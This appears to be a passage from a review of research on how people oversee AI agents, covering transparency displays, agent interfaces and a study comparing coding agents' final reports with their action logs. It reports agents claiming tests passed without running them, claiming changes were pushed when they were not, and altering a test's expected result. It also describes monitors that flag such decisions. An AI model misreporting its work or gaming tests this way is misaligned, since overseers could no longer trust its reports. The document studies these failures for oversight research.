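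The display also has to contain some sign of the errors. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) lists people's ability to detect the relevant cues as one of the preconditions for successful monitoring. A panel can reveal that the pilot skipped identification, but it can't reveal that a report from the E-2C is false if the pilot accepts the report and the panel shows it as true. Even an excellent panel would appear useless in a test that included only false reports, and users might seem safer than they would be in practice if the test included only skipped steps. A fair test includes both kinds of error in realistic proportions and gives separate results for each.

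Researchers can plant errors, for example by removing a condition from one of the pilot's rules. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* describes the same approach with a language model. The model refused an instruction to state a falsehood, so the test's developers had a program insert errors into its drafts. They chose types of error that earlier studies had found common in machine-written summaries. The test also scores whether people leave correct statements alone, because otherwise someone could do well by objecting to everything.

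To isolate the effect of the reasoning, a comparison group should see the same recommendations and the same facts about the world without the reasons. Taylor and colleagues' study didn't fully isolate this effect because its reduced panel also left out the enemy's range. Researchers can also show a comparison group a meaningless explanation. In one experiment that Berger and colleagues reanalysed, some participants saw an AI's prediction with a random heatmap, highlighting that looked like an explanation but explained nothing. If people accept more advice with a meaningless explanation than with none, its mere presence is persuading them.

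A display that improves decisions may still be too slow or tiring to use. In *Agent Reasoning Transparency*, Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017) recorded decision times and workload in two experiments with the convoy agent RoboLeader. They measured workload partly with the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire on which people rate factors such as mental demand, time pressure and frustration. Participants also looked for targets while supervising the convoy, so the experiments could show whether reading the agent's reasons distracted them from other work. Wright and colleagues counted wrong acceptances and wrong rejections separately and compared how long participants took over each.

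Such experiments are more expensive than checklists, with which Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) contrast them in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* An auditor might use a checklist to confirm that a system has a stop button, but this doesn't show whether anyone would press it at the right time. Langer and colleagues warn that reliable conclusions from experiments often require several studies and may not carry over to a different setting.

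Errors that are rare in real use are especially hard to study. If the pilot is wrong once in 100 decisions, researchers would need about 10,000 decisions to observe 100 errors, so they usually make errors more common in their experiments. In the datasets from *Beyond AI advice*, the AI was wrong 23 percent of the time. But people who often see an agent fail are likely to become more suspicious of it, so they may catch errors in the laboratory that they would miss at work.

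The best level of suspicion also depends on how common errors are. Suppose users have the same discrimination as with Display B, the pilot is wrong once in 100 decisions, and both kinds of mistake are equally harmful. To minimize total harm, users should accept nearly everything, including about 95 percent of the wrong recommendations. If misuse is 100 times as harmful as disuse, they should accept only about 18 percent of the wrong ones, even though they would also reject about 18 percent of the correct ones. A test with frequent errors can show that a panel helps users tell good decisions from bad, but how often they should overrule the agent in real use depends on how rare and harmful its errors are in that setting.

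## Experiments on whether seeing an agent's reasoning improves reliance

In the test of the question-answering SAP, people looked for faults in recordings. In most later experiments, an agent makes recommendations, some of them wrong, and the user accepts or refuses them. Much of this research concerns military vehicles and uses the SAT levels to decide what each group of users sees. The results conflict. One display of reasons led users to refuse more bad advice, another led them to accept more good advice, and in one experiment adding a single detail removed most of the benefit.

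### IMPACT: choosing between two plans

In the IMPACT experiments, participants defended a military base by directing a mixed team of unmanned vehicles. For each mission, they were supposed to accept the agent's recommended plan if it was right and choose the agent's alternative if it was not.

In *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016), each participant used three versions of the display. The first showed the agent's plans, the second added its reasons, and the third added projected outcomes and their uncertainty. The agent's first choice was wrong in three of every eight missions because outside information, such as the commander's intent, favoured the other plan. A participant who always followed the recommendation would therefore have been right 62.5 percent of the time. Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues (2020)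 used a similar base-defence task and also measured response time, workload and trust calibration.

Tatasciore and colleagues (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, count both experiments among those in which more transparency led to more accurate use of the agent's advice without slower decisions or higher perceived workload. They also list both among those in which trust and usability ratings rose. However, Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues, from the same research programme, report slower decisions in the second experiment.

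Users liked the information about uncertainty less than the rest of the display. *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues, 2016) reports that usability seemed to fall when the interface showed uncertainty, although participants performed better and relied more on key parts of the interface. *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (Chen, Barnes and colleagues, 2017), an overview of the programme, reports that adding uncertainty did not raise trust any further. *Insights Into Human-Agent Teaming*, which covers two transparency studies, warns that showing uncertainty may lower both trust and usability. A designer who removed the uncertainty information for that reason might lose the improvement in performance.

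### The Autonomous Squad Member: trust without decisions

Boyce and colleagues tested displays for the infantry robot on 45 students, 15 for each display. The students watched the robot travel through six scenarios and answered questions about it. They never had to accept or reject anything it proposed, so the experiment measured awareness and trust but not reliance.

The first display had four icons that turned green, yellow or red to show the state of the robot's perception, battery, mechanical condition and communications. The second added coloured zones to the map. A red zone might indicate possible shelling or difficult ground, and a green zone might indicate support from friendly units or ground easy to cross. The third display added a second set of icons showing the robot's predicted condition at the end of the scenario, and used opacity to mark zones the robot was uncertain about.

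On a questionnaire adapted from the one by Jian and colleagues, average trust changed as follows.

| Display | Trust before | Trust after |
|---|---|---|
| Status | 54.6 | 52.7 |
| Status and zones | 57.2 | 60.7 |
| Status, zones and projections | 61.5 | 60.1 |

The changes differed across the three groups, but the difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.045). When Boyce and colleagues compared the groups in pairs and corrected for multiple comparisons, they found no significant differences. A second trust questionnaire did not show the pattern clearly either.

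The groups were also about equally aware of the situation. On four questions that everyone could answer from their display, they averaged 78, 78 and 76 percent. A test of all four questions together suggested some difference between the groups, but follow-up tests on the individual questions showed none. The groups differed much more on a question about why one of the robot's resources had fallen, which the first display did not show. Students with that display scored 31 percent, against 86 and 79 percent for the other two groups, which mostly confirms that people can read information they are shown.

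Boyce and colleagues also asked the students which parts of the display they found useful. In the second group, 11 of 15 named the zones. In the third group, 12 named the current-status icons, only three named the zones, and nobody named the predictions or the uncertainty markings. Students in this group had the fullest display but seem to have relied mainly on its simplest part. Boyce and colleagues suggest making the predicted icons look less like the current ones, and they consider the experiment better suited as a pilot study because the groups were so small.

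The research programme's own summaries are more positive. *Human-Autonomy Teaming And Agent Transparency* (2016), which covers both the Squad Member and IMPACT, reports that performance and trust calibration improved as transparency increased. A 2017 paper with the same title repeats this. The summaries may rest on IMPACT or on other Squad Member experiments, but this one does not support them. Its participants made no decisions that could improve, and the researchers did not vary the robot's reliability, so they could not tell whether trust followed it.

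### RoboLeader: how one more detail made users less careful

Wright and colleagues ran two experiments with RoboLeader, each with three groups of 20 participants. Each participant guided a convoy of three vehicles through three missions of about half an hour each. Six times in each mission, RoboLeader recommended leaving the planned route because of a possible hazard ahead. Four of the six recommendations were correct. Participants also watched camera feeds for threats and answered questions from their commander.

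Participants had enough information to catch every mistake RoboLeader made. They could learn from the commander's messages whether a hazard marked on the map was real or had cleared, so they could have chosen the right route without RoboLeader. They also had time to think, because once they acknowledged a recommendation, the simulation paused until they made a decision.

In the first experiment, one group saw only the recommendation. Another also saw the reason for it, such as a possible roadside bomb. The last group saw the reason and how long ago RoboLeader had received the report, for example one hour or six. In the second experiment, the map also showed hazards on the alternative route, and RoboLeader gave reasons that covered both routes and explained how it had weighed each hazard.

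| Display | Wrong recommendations accepted, of 6 | Correct recommendations rejected, of 12 | d' | c | Trust, from 12 to 84 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: recommendation only | 3.25 | 0.85 | 1.4 | −0.8 | 58.6 |
| Experiment 1: with reason | 1.14 | 1.10 | 2.2 | −0.2 | 54.4 |
| Experiment 1: with reason and age | 2.65 | 0.75 | 1.7 | −0.7 | 61.6 |
| Experiment 2: recommendation only | 1.00 | 3.75 | 1.5 | 0.2 | 51.0 |
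| Experiment 2: with reasons | 0.90 | 3.80 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 51.8 |
| Experiment 2: with reasons and age | 1.50 | 3.10 | 1.3 | 0.0 | 52.0 |

The values of discrimination (d') and bias (c) follow from the group averages, so they are rougher than values calculated for each person.

In the first experiment, showing participants the reason cut their acceptance of wrong recommendations by almost two-thirds and made them reject only slightly more of the correct ones, so they were better at telling the two apart. Eight participants accepted all six wrong recommendations, and six of those eight had seen no reasons.

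Participants learned little from the reason, since the hazard was already marked on the map. It may have helped by directing them to the relevant message from the commander. If RoboLeader cites fog, for example, a participant knows to look for a message about fog and may find that the fog has cleared.

Adding the age of the report undid most of this improvement. Older reports are more likely to be out of date, but participants had no rule for how old was too old, and Wright and colleagues think this ambiguity led them to defer to the agent. The instructions may also have contributed, because participants had been told that the proposed route was at least as safe as the original, which made accepting it look like the safe choice for anyone who was unsure.

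The display with the age did better on other measures. Participants who saw it trusted RoboLeader significantly more than those who saw the reason alone, and rated it easier to use. They also reported less frustration and time pressure, and answered more questions about their surroundings correctly. Wright and colleagues suspect that these participants had time to look around because they were neglecting the choice of route.

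### What a fuller map changed

In the second RoboLeader experiment, all three groups accepted few wrong recommendations, and neither showing the agent's reasons nor showing the age of its information made a significant difference. Wright and colleagues conclude that giving users more information about their surroundings may offset some of the harm from confusing explanations.

Wright and colleagues measured complacency by counting wrong acceptances, which leaves out the correct recommendations people rejected. Among participants who saw only the recommendation, those in the second experiment, which used the fuller map, rejected 3.75 correct recommendations on average, compared with 0.85 in the first. They chose the right route 13.2 times out of 18, compared with 14.1. They were about as good at telling correct recommendations from wrong ones, but they leaned slightly toward rejection, whereas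 the first group had leaned toward acceptance. The fuller map seems to have made people more suspicious without making them much better at spotting errors. The two experiments had different participants, and comparing two routes is harder than checking one, so the map may not be the only cause.

The explanations did not correct this suspicion, even though they showed participants how RoboLeader had weighed the hazards. When they saw the explanations, participants took about 12.5 seconds per decision, compared with 10.9 without them, and made almost the same number of mistakes.

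In the second experiment, participants who scored lower on a working memory test accepted more wrong recommendations. Participants whose questionnaire answers suggested a tendency toward complacency trusted RoboLeader less and rejected more of its correct recommendations, which is almost the opposite of complacent behavior. It is therefore doubtful that a designer could use such a questionnaire to decide who needs a fuller display.

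### Accepting more good advice without rejecting more bad advice

Tatasciore and colleagues got a different result with another unmanned-vehicle task. Each of 131 students chose between two vehicles in 200 missions, weighing how long each would take to arrive, how easily others could spot it and how much fuel it would use. Rain and other conditions along the route could change these values. A program called the Recommender suggested one of the vehicles and was right 75 percent of the time. Students had up to 25 seconds to decide and then learned whether they and the Recommender had been right.

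For half of the 200 missions, the display showed little of the Recommender's reasoning beyond the weight it gave each factor. For the other half, graphs also showed which conditions it had taken into account, how much it had added or subtracted for each and which vehicle it rated better on each measure. Both displays gave participants the facts they needed to work out the answer themselves, which they had practised on 20 missions. The following results are from the 64 participants who saw no information about the Recommender's confidence.

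| Measure | Less reasoning | More reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice accepted | 85% | 91% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 72% | 73% |
| d' | 1.79 | 2.18 |
| c | −0.23 | −0.40 |
| Time to reach a correct decision | 11.9 seconds | 10.7 seconds |
| Workload, from 1 to 10 | 4.6 | 4.3 |
| Trust, from 1 to 5 | 2.3 | 2.6 |

The fuller display was better on nearly every measure, but almost all the improvement came from participants accepting more correct recommendations. At these rates, in 100 missions with 75 correct recommendations, participants accepted about 4.5 more correct recommendations and rejected only about 0.25 more wrong ones. They were right about 86.5 percent of the time instead of 82.

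Tatasciore and colleagues describe this as more accurate use of the automation and a stronger bias toward agreeing with it. Both descriptions are correct, but the stronger bias did not involve more misuse in this experiment. If users accept more good advice and the same amount of bad advice, c becomes more negative because they are accepting more advice overall.

It is still surprising that misuse did not fall, because the fuller display contained evidence of the Recommender's mistakes. When the Recommender overlooked a condition such as rain, the symbol for that condition was missing from the graph, and when it miscalculated a condition's effect, the graph showed the wrong number. However, a user who spotted a mistake also had to work out whether it mattered. In a tenth of the missions in which the advice was right, the graphs contained an error that did not change the answer. The researchers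 included these missions so that participants could not simply reject the advice whenever they saw a mistake.

Participants may also have used the graphs as a shortcut, accepting the recommended vehicle once they saw that it had more green borders, which marked the better scores. This would make decisions faster and raise confidence in good advice, but it would not help them notice a wrong number. The experiment did not record where participants looked, so this explanation is a guess.

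### Telling users how confident the agent is

The other 67 participants also saw whether the Recommender was "highly" or "somewhat" confident in its advice. The researchers explained beforehand that these labels meant 90 and 60 percent, and the labels were accurate. The labels still made no overall difference to accuracy, speed, workload or trust.

Participants used the confidence labels. With the less detailed display, they rejected 74 percent of the wrong recommendations labelled "somewhat confident" but only 62 percent of those labelled "highly confident". They were also more reluctant to accept correct advice when the Recommender's label showed less confidence. The labels changed how suspicious participants were from one mission to the next but did not help them tell correct advice from wrong advice with the same label. Seeing more of the reasoning did not change this.

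An earlier experiment, McGuirl and Sarter (2006), found a clearer benefit, according to Tatasciore and colleagues. It gave pilots a system that advised them about ice on their aircraft. Pilots who saw how confident the system was followed its wrong advice less often than pilots who knew only its overall reliability. A confidence label is most useful when it is strong enough to change the best decision, as it was for these pilots. When their system had low confidence, it was right only 25 percent of the time, so they could do better by doing the opposite of what it advised. The Recommender's low-confidence advice was still right 60 percent of the time, so someone with nothing else to go on should have accepted it.

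### Novices and experts

*Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2020) studied explanations of an agent that had learned to play a simple strategy game by trial and error. Unlike a Soar pilot, this agent has no stack of goals to show. One explanation highlighted the parts of the game that most influenced the agent's choice. The other used bars to show how much reward of each kind the agent expected from each option. The researchers divided 124 people with no training in AI into four groups, which saw the first explanation, the second, both or neither.

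Only the people who saw both explanations understood the agent significantly better than those who saw neither, but the combination placed a disproportionate mental load on them. In some situations, they were worse than every other group at predicting the agent's next action. Someone can therefore give a better general account of how an agent works and still fail to predict its next action, which a supervisor with 20 seconds to step in needs to know.

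How much people already know may also matter. In *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* (2021), Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues had people work alongside an agent in Minecraft. Novices performed better when they could see how the agent made decisions, although the information could overload them. Experts performed worse with the explanations, apparently because reading them distracted them from a task they already knew how to do.

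Tatasciore and colleagues, however, cite experiments with experts in more realistic tasks, including nuclear plant control and ship navigation, which generally found that transparency improved performance. The experts in Minecraft had to act alongside the agent while reading about it. Reading displays is already part of supervising a nuclear plant, so the same explanation may take less time away from other work there.

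### Air traffic controllers judge two agents

Experts can also judge whether a reason is good, which student participants often cannot. In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Procter, De Ath and colleagues (2026) asked air traffic controllers to watch two agents manage a simulated sector of airspace and comment aloud. The agents, Hawk and Falcon, are part of Project Bluebird, which explores how agents could help controllers by proposing changes to an aircraft's height or heading.

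The display marks the aircraft that each agent treats as relevant, meaning those that limit what it can safely and efficiently do with a selected aircraft. Controllers already think in these terms, so they could compare the agent's choice with their own. Hawk follows rules and does not plan beyond its next instruction. It marks any aircraft that might come too close to the selected one. Falcon plans routes for many aircraft together, and the display draws these plans on the map.

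In one case, Hawk marked an aircraft as relevant because a faster one was behind it. The controllers disagreed. The speed difference was 12 knots, which one called "basically nothing". At that rate, the faster aircraft would take 25 minutes to gain five nautical miles, the minimum horizontal separation. The controllers could tell from the marking that Hawk was too cautious about aircraft catching up with one another, which they could not have learned from an instruction to change heading alone.

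The display helped less when the agent failed to act. The controllers could not understand why Hawk kept giving headings to an aircraft that they would have allowed to return to its own navigation. Hawk's history of instructions showed that Hawk had not allowed this, but the display did not explain why. The SAP's designers faced the same difficulty with the question "Why didn't you fire your missile?"

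Falcon's plans gave the controllers more to judge, but the controllers found this agent harder to follow because each plan depended on many other aircraft. Controllers lost trust when an agent repeatedly failed to make an early plan for a pair of aircraft. They could also understand an agent and accept that it was safe, but still not trust it because it did not control traffic as they thought a professional should.

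This fits Chen and colleagues' 2014 prediction that transparency should lower trust in an agent that performs badly. But the controllers' standards differ from reliability. An overcautious agent may keep aircraft safely apart while wasting fuel and annoying the people who watch it. Procter and colleagues describe their findings as preliminary. The controllers did not have to accept or reject the agents' instructions, so it is unclear whether they would have caught dangerous ones or overruled too many safe ones.

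### Why the results differ

According to Tatasciore and colleagues, three reviews of the wider research (Bhaskara and colleagues, 2020; van de Merwe and colleagues, 2022; Sargent and colleagues, 2023) found that greater transparency can accompany more accurate use of automation without slower decisions or higher workload. But researchers design transparency differently for each task, and few of the reviewed experiments found benefits on every measure. More accurate use can also mean either less misuse, as with the reason shown in RoboLeader's first experiment, or less disuse, as with the Recommender's graphs.

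| Experiment | How often the agent was wrong | What could reveal a mistake | Main effect of showing reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMPACT, first experiment | 3 in 8 | Information the agent had not used | More accurate decisions |
| RoboLeader, first experiment | 1 in 3 | A message from the commander | Fewer wrong recommendations accepted |
| RoboLeader, second experiment | 1 in 3 | A message from the commander, with hazards on both routes to compare | No clear effect |
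| Recommender | 1 in 4 | A missing condition or a wrong number in a graph | More correct recommendations accepted |

The difference is probably explained in large part by how easily users could check the agent's reasons. In the first RoboLeader experiment, the agent gave one reason, and a message from someone else could show that it was wrong. In the second, the user had to consider several hazards on two routes, so checking the explanation took nearly as much work as choosing the route. The Recommender's errors were also visible, but to find one and decide whether it mattered, the user had to redo part of the calculation.

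The same difference could arise with the simulated pilot. If it attacks an aircraft because the E-2C reported it as hostile, a user who has just heard over the radio that the aircraft is friendly can reject the attack at once. If the reason is instead a high threat score that combines speed, heading and altitude, the user would have to assess the aircraft from scratch.

How users behaved without reasons also limited how much seeing reasons could change. In RoboLeader's first experiment, participants without reasons accepted more than half of the wrong recommendations but rejected only 7 percent of the correct ones, so there was much more misuse to reduce than disuse. Participants who used the Recommender's simpler display rejected 15 percent of its correct advice, which left more room to reduce disuse. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because participants in RoboLeader's second experiment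 rejected nearly a third of its correct recommendations and the reasons did not help.

Time pressure explains less than one might expect. RoboLeader's users could take as long as they liked once the simulation paused, yet the age of a report still made them less careful. The Recommender's users typically reached correct decisions in less than half the time available. Pressure from other tasks may matter more for confidence information. Tatasciore and colleagues point out that in earlier experiments where graded warnings improved performance, participants were also doing a second task. They may have relied more on the warnings because they had less time to check for themselves.

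Results differ even between similar tasks. Tatasciore and colleagues describe another experiment on managing unmanned vehicles, in which Bhaskara and colleagues (2021) found that more transparency made people less likely to reject wrong advice and worse at telling it from right advice. Tatasciore and colleagues suggest that people do not always examine the extra information closely enough to check the advice. If so, a detailed explanation could make wrong advice look well founded to someone who only skims the explanation.

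People may look even less closely when an agent is usually right. Before each block of decisions, Gegoff and colleagues (2023) told participants how reliable the automation would be. More transparency helped participants reject wrong advice in the less reliable blocks but not in the more reliable ones, perhaps because they saw little point in checking. The agents in IMPACT, RoboLeader and the Recommender experiment were all wrong at least a quarter of the time, so the results may overstate how closely users would read a more reliable agent's reasons.

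## Displaying the reasoning of language-model agents

A simulated pilot reports only what its developers arranged for it to report, whereas a language-model agent writes much of its own account. Such an agent is a program that repeatedly calls a language model (a neural network that produces text) and carries out the model's requests to use tools such as a web browser or a command line. The model usually writes a plan first, may write out its reasoning along the way, and ends with a report. Designers can easily display all this text, but checking whether it matches what the agent did and why is harder.

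### What a panel can read

Suppose a family of two adults and two small children asks an agent how much they would save by buying annual aquarium passes instead of daily tickets. A panel could use five records of the agent's work.

| Record | Example | What produces it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated plan | "Find both sets of prices, then compare the totals." | The language model | Whether the agent follows the plan |
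| Written reasoning | "I can't find a child's price, so I'll estimate it." | The language model | Whether this thought led to the next action |
| Tool calls and results | A request for the ticket page, and the text of the page | The software around the model | Why the agent chose that page |
| Final report | "Annual passes would be cheaper." | The language model | Which steps support the answer |
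| Activations | Long lists of numbers inside the network | The model's computation | What the numbers mean |

The goal displayed for a Soar agent corresponds to a data structure in the agent's working memory. That structure drives the agent's action because the agent's rules match against it.

A language model, by contrast, computes each new piece of text from everything it has read and written so far. A sentence such as "I need the child's price" can therefore influence what comes next, but so can everything else in the text, and the model's written reasoning may omit whatever influenced it most.

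### Watching and stopping an agent

*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source interface from Microsoft for agents that browse the web, write code and handle files. After the user types a task, the agent proposes a plan as a list of steps in plain language. The user can edit the steps or ask for changes, and the agent starts only after the user accepts the plan. For example, a user who knows that only the manufacturer sells a certain laptop charger can replace "find charger on Amazon.com" with a step that names the manufacturer's site.

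The plan is a list of steps that the user sees and the agent works from, so editing it changes the agent's instructions. This makes the plan the closest equivalent to the pilot's list of goals. However, a step such as "find the ticket prices" leaves the agent to decide which website to trust and what to do if a price is missing, and the plan does not show these decisions.

While the agent works, one half of the screen shows its actions in text and the other half shows the browser it is controlling. The interface groups the actions under the steps of the plan and collapses each group when the step is complete. The user can pause the agent at any time, take over the browser and hand it back. The agent asks for approval before actions it cannot undo. It can also ask for help, but its designers told it to do so as little as possible.

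At the end, the user can review the actions or ask follow-up questions. The answers come from the same system that did the work, whereas the question-answering SAP used a separate explanation agent.

*Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Epperson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) presents AGDebugger, a tool for developers whose agents work in teams and send one another messages. Five developers told the researchers that long conversations between agents were hard to follow. In one run, the agents exchanged 71 messages to answer a question about a baseball player's 1977 season. The log contained more than 6,000 words, and the answer was wrong.

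AGDebugger saves the agents' state before each message. A developer can pause the agents, return to an earlier message, edit it and run the conversation again from there. In a study with 14 participants, people mostly tried to correct the agents by giving more detailed instructions, simplifying a task or changing the plan.

Editing a message and running the agent again resembles the way Debrief tested a simulated pilot's reasons, by changing one item in memory and repeating the decision. But a language model usually picks its words partly at random, so the second run may differ from the first even if nobody changes anything. A developer who edits a message and gets a better answer therefore cannot be sure that the edit was responsible. Epperson and colleagues list this among the remaining problems. Repeating each version several times would help.

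### Whether users notice mistakes

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, ran three studies of Magentic-UI with 12 people each, all employees of a large technology firm. In the first, participants supervised several tasks at once, including the aquarium question. Ten of the twelve completed attempts at that question were wrong. In six attempts, the agent could not find the price for a child and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them found the right answer.

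Another participant asked for a pizza and two side dishes. The agent's log listed three items in the shopping cart, and the participant believed it, but the browser showed only two.

The second study compared three ways of summarizing a finished task. A flowchart showed the agent's steps. A short text linked its statements to screenshots. A specification listed the requirements the answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants recognized the error 39 percent of the time with the flowchart, 52 percent with the linked text and 65 percent with the specification. These differences are only a rough guide because each type of summary was used for different tasks. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process seemed reasonable. A flowchart can show a sensible series of steps even if the agent carried out one of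 them badly.

For the third study, the researchers added a specification to the full record of the agent's actions and linked the two. They compared this interface with the ordinary Magentic-UI record. Each participant checked four answers with each interface, and half the answers were wrong. The counts below are calculated from the averages Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues published.

| | Ordinary record | Record with specification |
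|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 (72.9%) | 37 of 48 (77.1%) |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Correct answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time to catch a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a correct answer, from 1 to 7 | 5.0 | 4.7 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer, from 1 to 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The specification helped people catch errors faster but did not help them catch more. The small gain in accuracy came entirely from their accepting two correct answers that users of the ordinary record had rejected.

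The change in confidence is more worrying. With the ordinary record, people felt less sure when they accepted a wrong answer than when they accepted a correct one, so their doubt could have prompted them to check again. With the specification, they were about equally confident in both cases. Green check marks beside the requirements may have contributed. The researchers added them by hand based on the agent's own account, so even requirements the agent wrongly claimed to have met had check marks.

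The study had only 12 participants, so the size of the effect on confidence is very uncertain. Participants could also use the web, and many did the task themselves, which may have reduced the difference in accuracy. Both interfaces displayed the agent's actions and explanations, so the study does not show whether people would have done better or worse without this information.

### Comparing a report with the log

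Several participants in the first Magentic-UI study looked mainly at the agent's final answer. Programmers who use coding agents often do the same. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, September 2026) cites interviews in which 17 developers said they relied on spot checks and rules of thumb instead of reviewing everything. The paper's own study measures how much of an agent's work appears in its final message.

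The study used SWE-chat, a public collection of sessions in which developers worked with coding agents on their own projects. It contains 5,851 sessions from 205 repositories, with 355,942 tool calls. Claude Code accounts for 83 percent of the sessions, and most of the rest come from OpenCode, Codex and Gemini CLI.

For each session, the researchers compared the agent's stated plan, the log of its tool calls and its final report. The software around the model, not the model itself, records the log. A small language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, split the plans and reports into separate intentions and claims. The researchers then sorted planned, logged and reported actions into six types, including READ for inspecting files, WRITE for creating or editing them and EXECUTE for running commands.

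The following invented session shows how the measures work. The agent's stated plan is to read a program's date parser, fix it, run the tests and commit the change (save it to the project's history). The agent then takes eight actions.

| | Logged action | Type | Matching claim in the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Open the date parser | READ | |
| 2 | Open a settings file | READ | |
| 3 | Edit the date parser | WRITE | "I fixed the date parser." |
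| 4 | Run a command that searches the test files for "date" | EXECUTE | |
| 5 | Open one of the tests | READ | |
| 6 | Change the result that this test expects | WRITE | |
| 7 | Run a command that lists the changed files | EXECUTE | |
| 8 | Commit the changes | EXECUTE | "I committed the changes." |

The agent also reports, "All tests pass." No action in the log supports this, because the agent searched the tests but never ran them.

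Omission is the share of logged actions that no claim refers to. Here the claims refer to two of the eight actions, so omission is 75 percent.

Recoverability measures how well a reader could reconstruct the log from the report alone. In the study, the reader was Claude Haiku 4.5, which listed the types of action that each report implied. The score is

`F1 = 2m ÷ (g + n)`

where g is the number of actions the reader lists, n is the number in the log and m is the number that match by type. A reader of this report might list one WRITE and two EXECUTE actions. All three types occur often enough in the log to match, so F1 is 6 ÷ 11, or about 0.55.

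Two further measures concern the plan. P, L and R are the sequences of action types in the plan, log and report, and vertical bars denote the number of items in a sequence. LCS is the length of the longest series of action types that appears in the same order in two sequences, even if other actions occur in between.

`Divergence = 1 − LCS(P, L) ÷ |P|`

`Repair = LCS(R, P) ÷ |R| − LCS(R, L) ÷ |R|`

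Divergence is 0 if the log contains every planned type in the planned order, and 1 if it contains none of them. Repair is positive if the report is closer to the plan than to the log, and negative if it is closer to the log.

The plan in the example is READ, WRITE, EXECUTE, EXECUTE. The log contains that series, so divergence is 0, although one of the two planned EXECUTE actions was supposed to run the tests. Repair is also 0, because the types in the report fit the plan and the log equally well. Neither measure shows what the user most needs to know, which is that the agent never ran the tests and changed the expected result of one of them.

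### What the self-report study found

On average, reports referred to 9.4 percent of logged actions. The average recoverability score was 0.202, which Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich describe as recovering about a fifth of the "action surface", meaning the types and numbers of actions an agent took.

Both figures largely reflect how short the reports were. The median session had 59 actions, and the median report had four claims. The researchers matched each claim to at most one action, so four claims could cover only about 7 percent of a typical log. If a reader listed one action for each claim and got all four right, F1 would be only 0.13. Most users would not want a report that mentioned all 59 actions.

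It matters more whether reports leave out the important actions, and the study provides little evidence on this. It identified 1,148 commands that are hard to reverse, such as those that delete whole folders, but does not report how many of them the agents mentioned. It does show that a short report is not a sign of trouble, since reports omitted only about 1.6 percentage points more of the log in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's work.

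Agents abandoned an average of 28 percent of their planned steps. Their reports did not generally resemble the plan more than the log (the median repair score was 0). But the more an agent departed from its plan, the more its report resembled the plan rather than its actions (correlation 0.55). This pattern remained after the researchers accounted for the lengths of the plan, log and report. The comparison used broad action types and reports with only a few claims, and it does not show that agents meant to mislead anyone.

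The researchers also tried to measure how many claims were false, but a manual check showed that their method was unreliable. They had used Claude Haiku 4.5 to judge whether the log supported claims that simple text matching could not place. In a sample of 99 of these claims, the model found support for 67 percent, but the researchers found support for only 36 percent. They therefore drew no conclusion from the model's estimate that 35 percent of all claims lacked support. Because the model accepted too many claims, it probably also overcounted the actions that appeared in reports, so the true share of actions reported may be below 9.4 percent.

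The hand check found clear examples. One agent reported that all tests had passed when it had only searched the test files. Another reported that it had sent its changes to a shared server, but the log contained no such command.

### Linking claims to logged actions

One remedy is to link each claim to the action that supports it. In the example, "I committed the changes" would link to action 8, and "All tests pass" would have no link. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich recommend treating claims about results differently from claims about actions. A claim that the tests pass should link to the command that ran them, and the interface should mark the claim if no command did.

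Links alone do not help users find important actions that the report leaves out, such as changing the test. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) developed the Evidence-Grounded Behavior Graph to help users find these actions. They explain the need for it using Endsley's three levels of situation awareness. They apply the method to an agent's working session in four steps.

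1. A program divides the session into pieces of evidence, such as a paragraph the agent wrote or a tool call with its result. Each piece keeps a link to its source.
2. The program groups the pieces into behaviors, each of which links a request to the agent's actions and its response.
3. It groups related behaviors by task and connects the groups.
4. A language model acting as a monitor reads the result, picks out decisions the user should check and cites the evidence.

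The first three steps use fixed rules, so no language model can invent evidence there. The fourth relies on the monitor's judgement.

Sun and colleagues tested the method partly on 100 sessions from SWE-chat in which the user had objected to something the agent did. The monitor was given only what happened before the objection and had to identify the decision that prompted it. On a scale from 0 to 1, eight models scored between 0.26 and 0.51 when they read the original record. With the graph, they scored between 0.28 and 0.52, and seven of the eight improved. Even the best score was far from perfect, so a user who checked only the flagged decisions would miss others they would object to.

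Links to the log also have more basic limits. The log may not match the world, as with the shopping cart that contained two items instead of three. An action may also have taken place but not be enough to show that the work is correct. Sun and colleagues created 500 changes that made a program behave differently from its documentation without failing any of its existing tests. If an agent reported "All tests pass" for such a program, a link to the test run would be accurate, but the program would still be wrong.

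A log also cannot show what the agent should have done but did not. In the third Magentic-UI study, some participants wondered whether the agent had missed better sources, but they could not find out from the record of the pages it visited.

*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) adds that an agent may itself write the explanation, validation and statement of confidence that justify its action. If an agent writes its own tests, a link to a successful test run is weaker evidence than it appears. The paper recommends that people focus their attention before consequential changes that are hard to reverse, when uncertainty is high, and when an action affects other people. Asking for approval at every step can lead people to agree without looking.

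The log shows that the agent changed the test but not why. The old expected result may have been wrong, or the agent may have changed the test just to make it pass. A user might read the agent's written reasoning to find out which.

### Whether written reasoning is faithful

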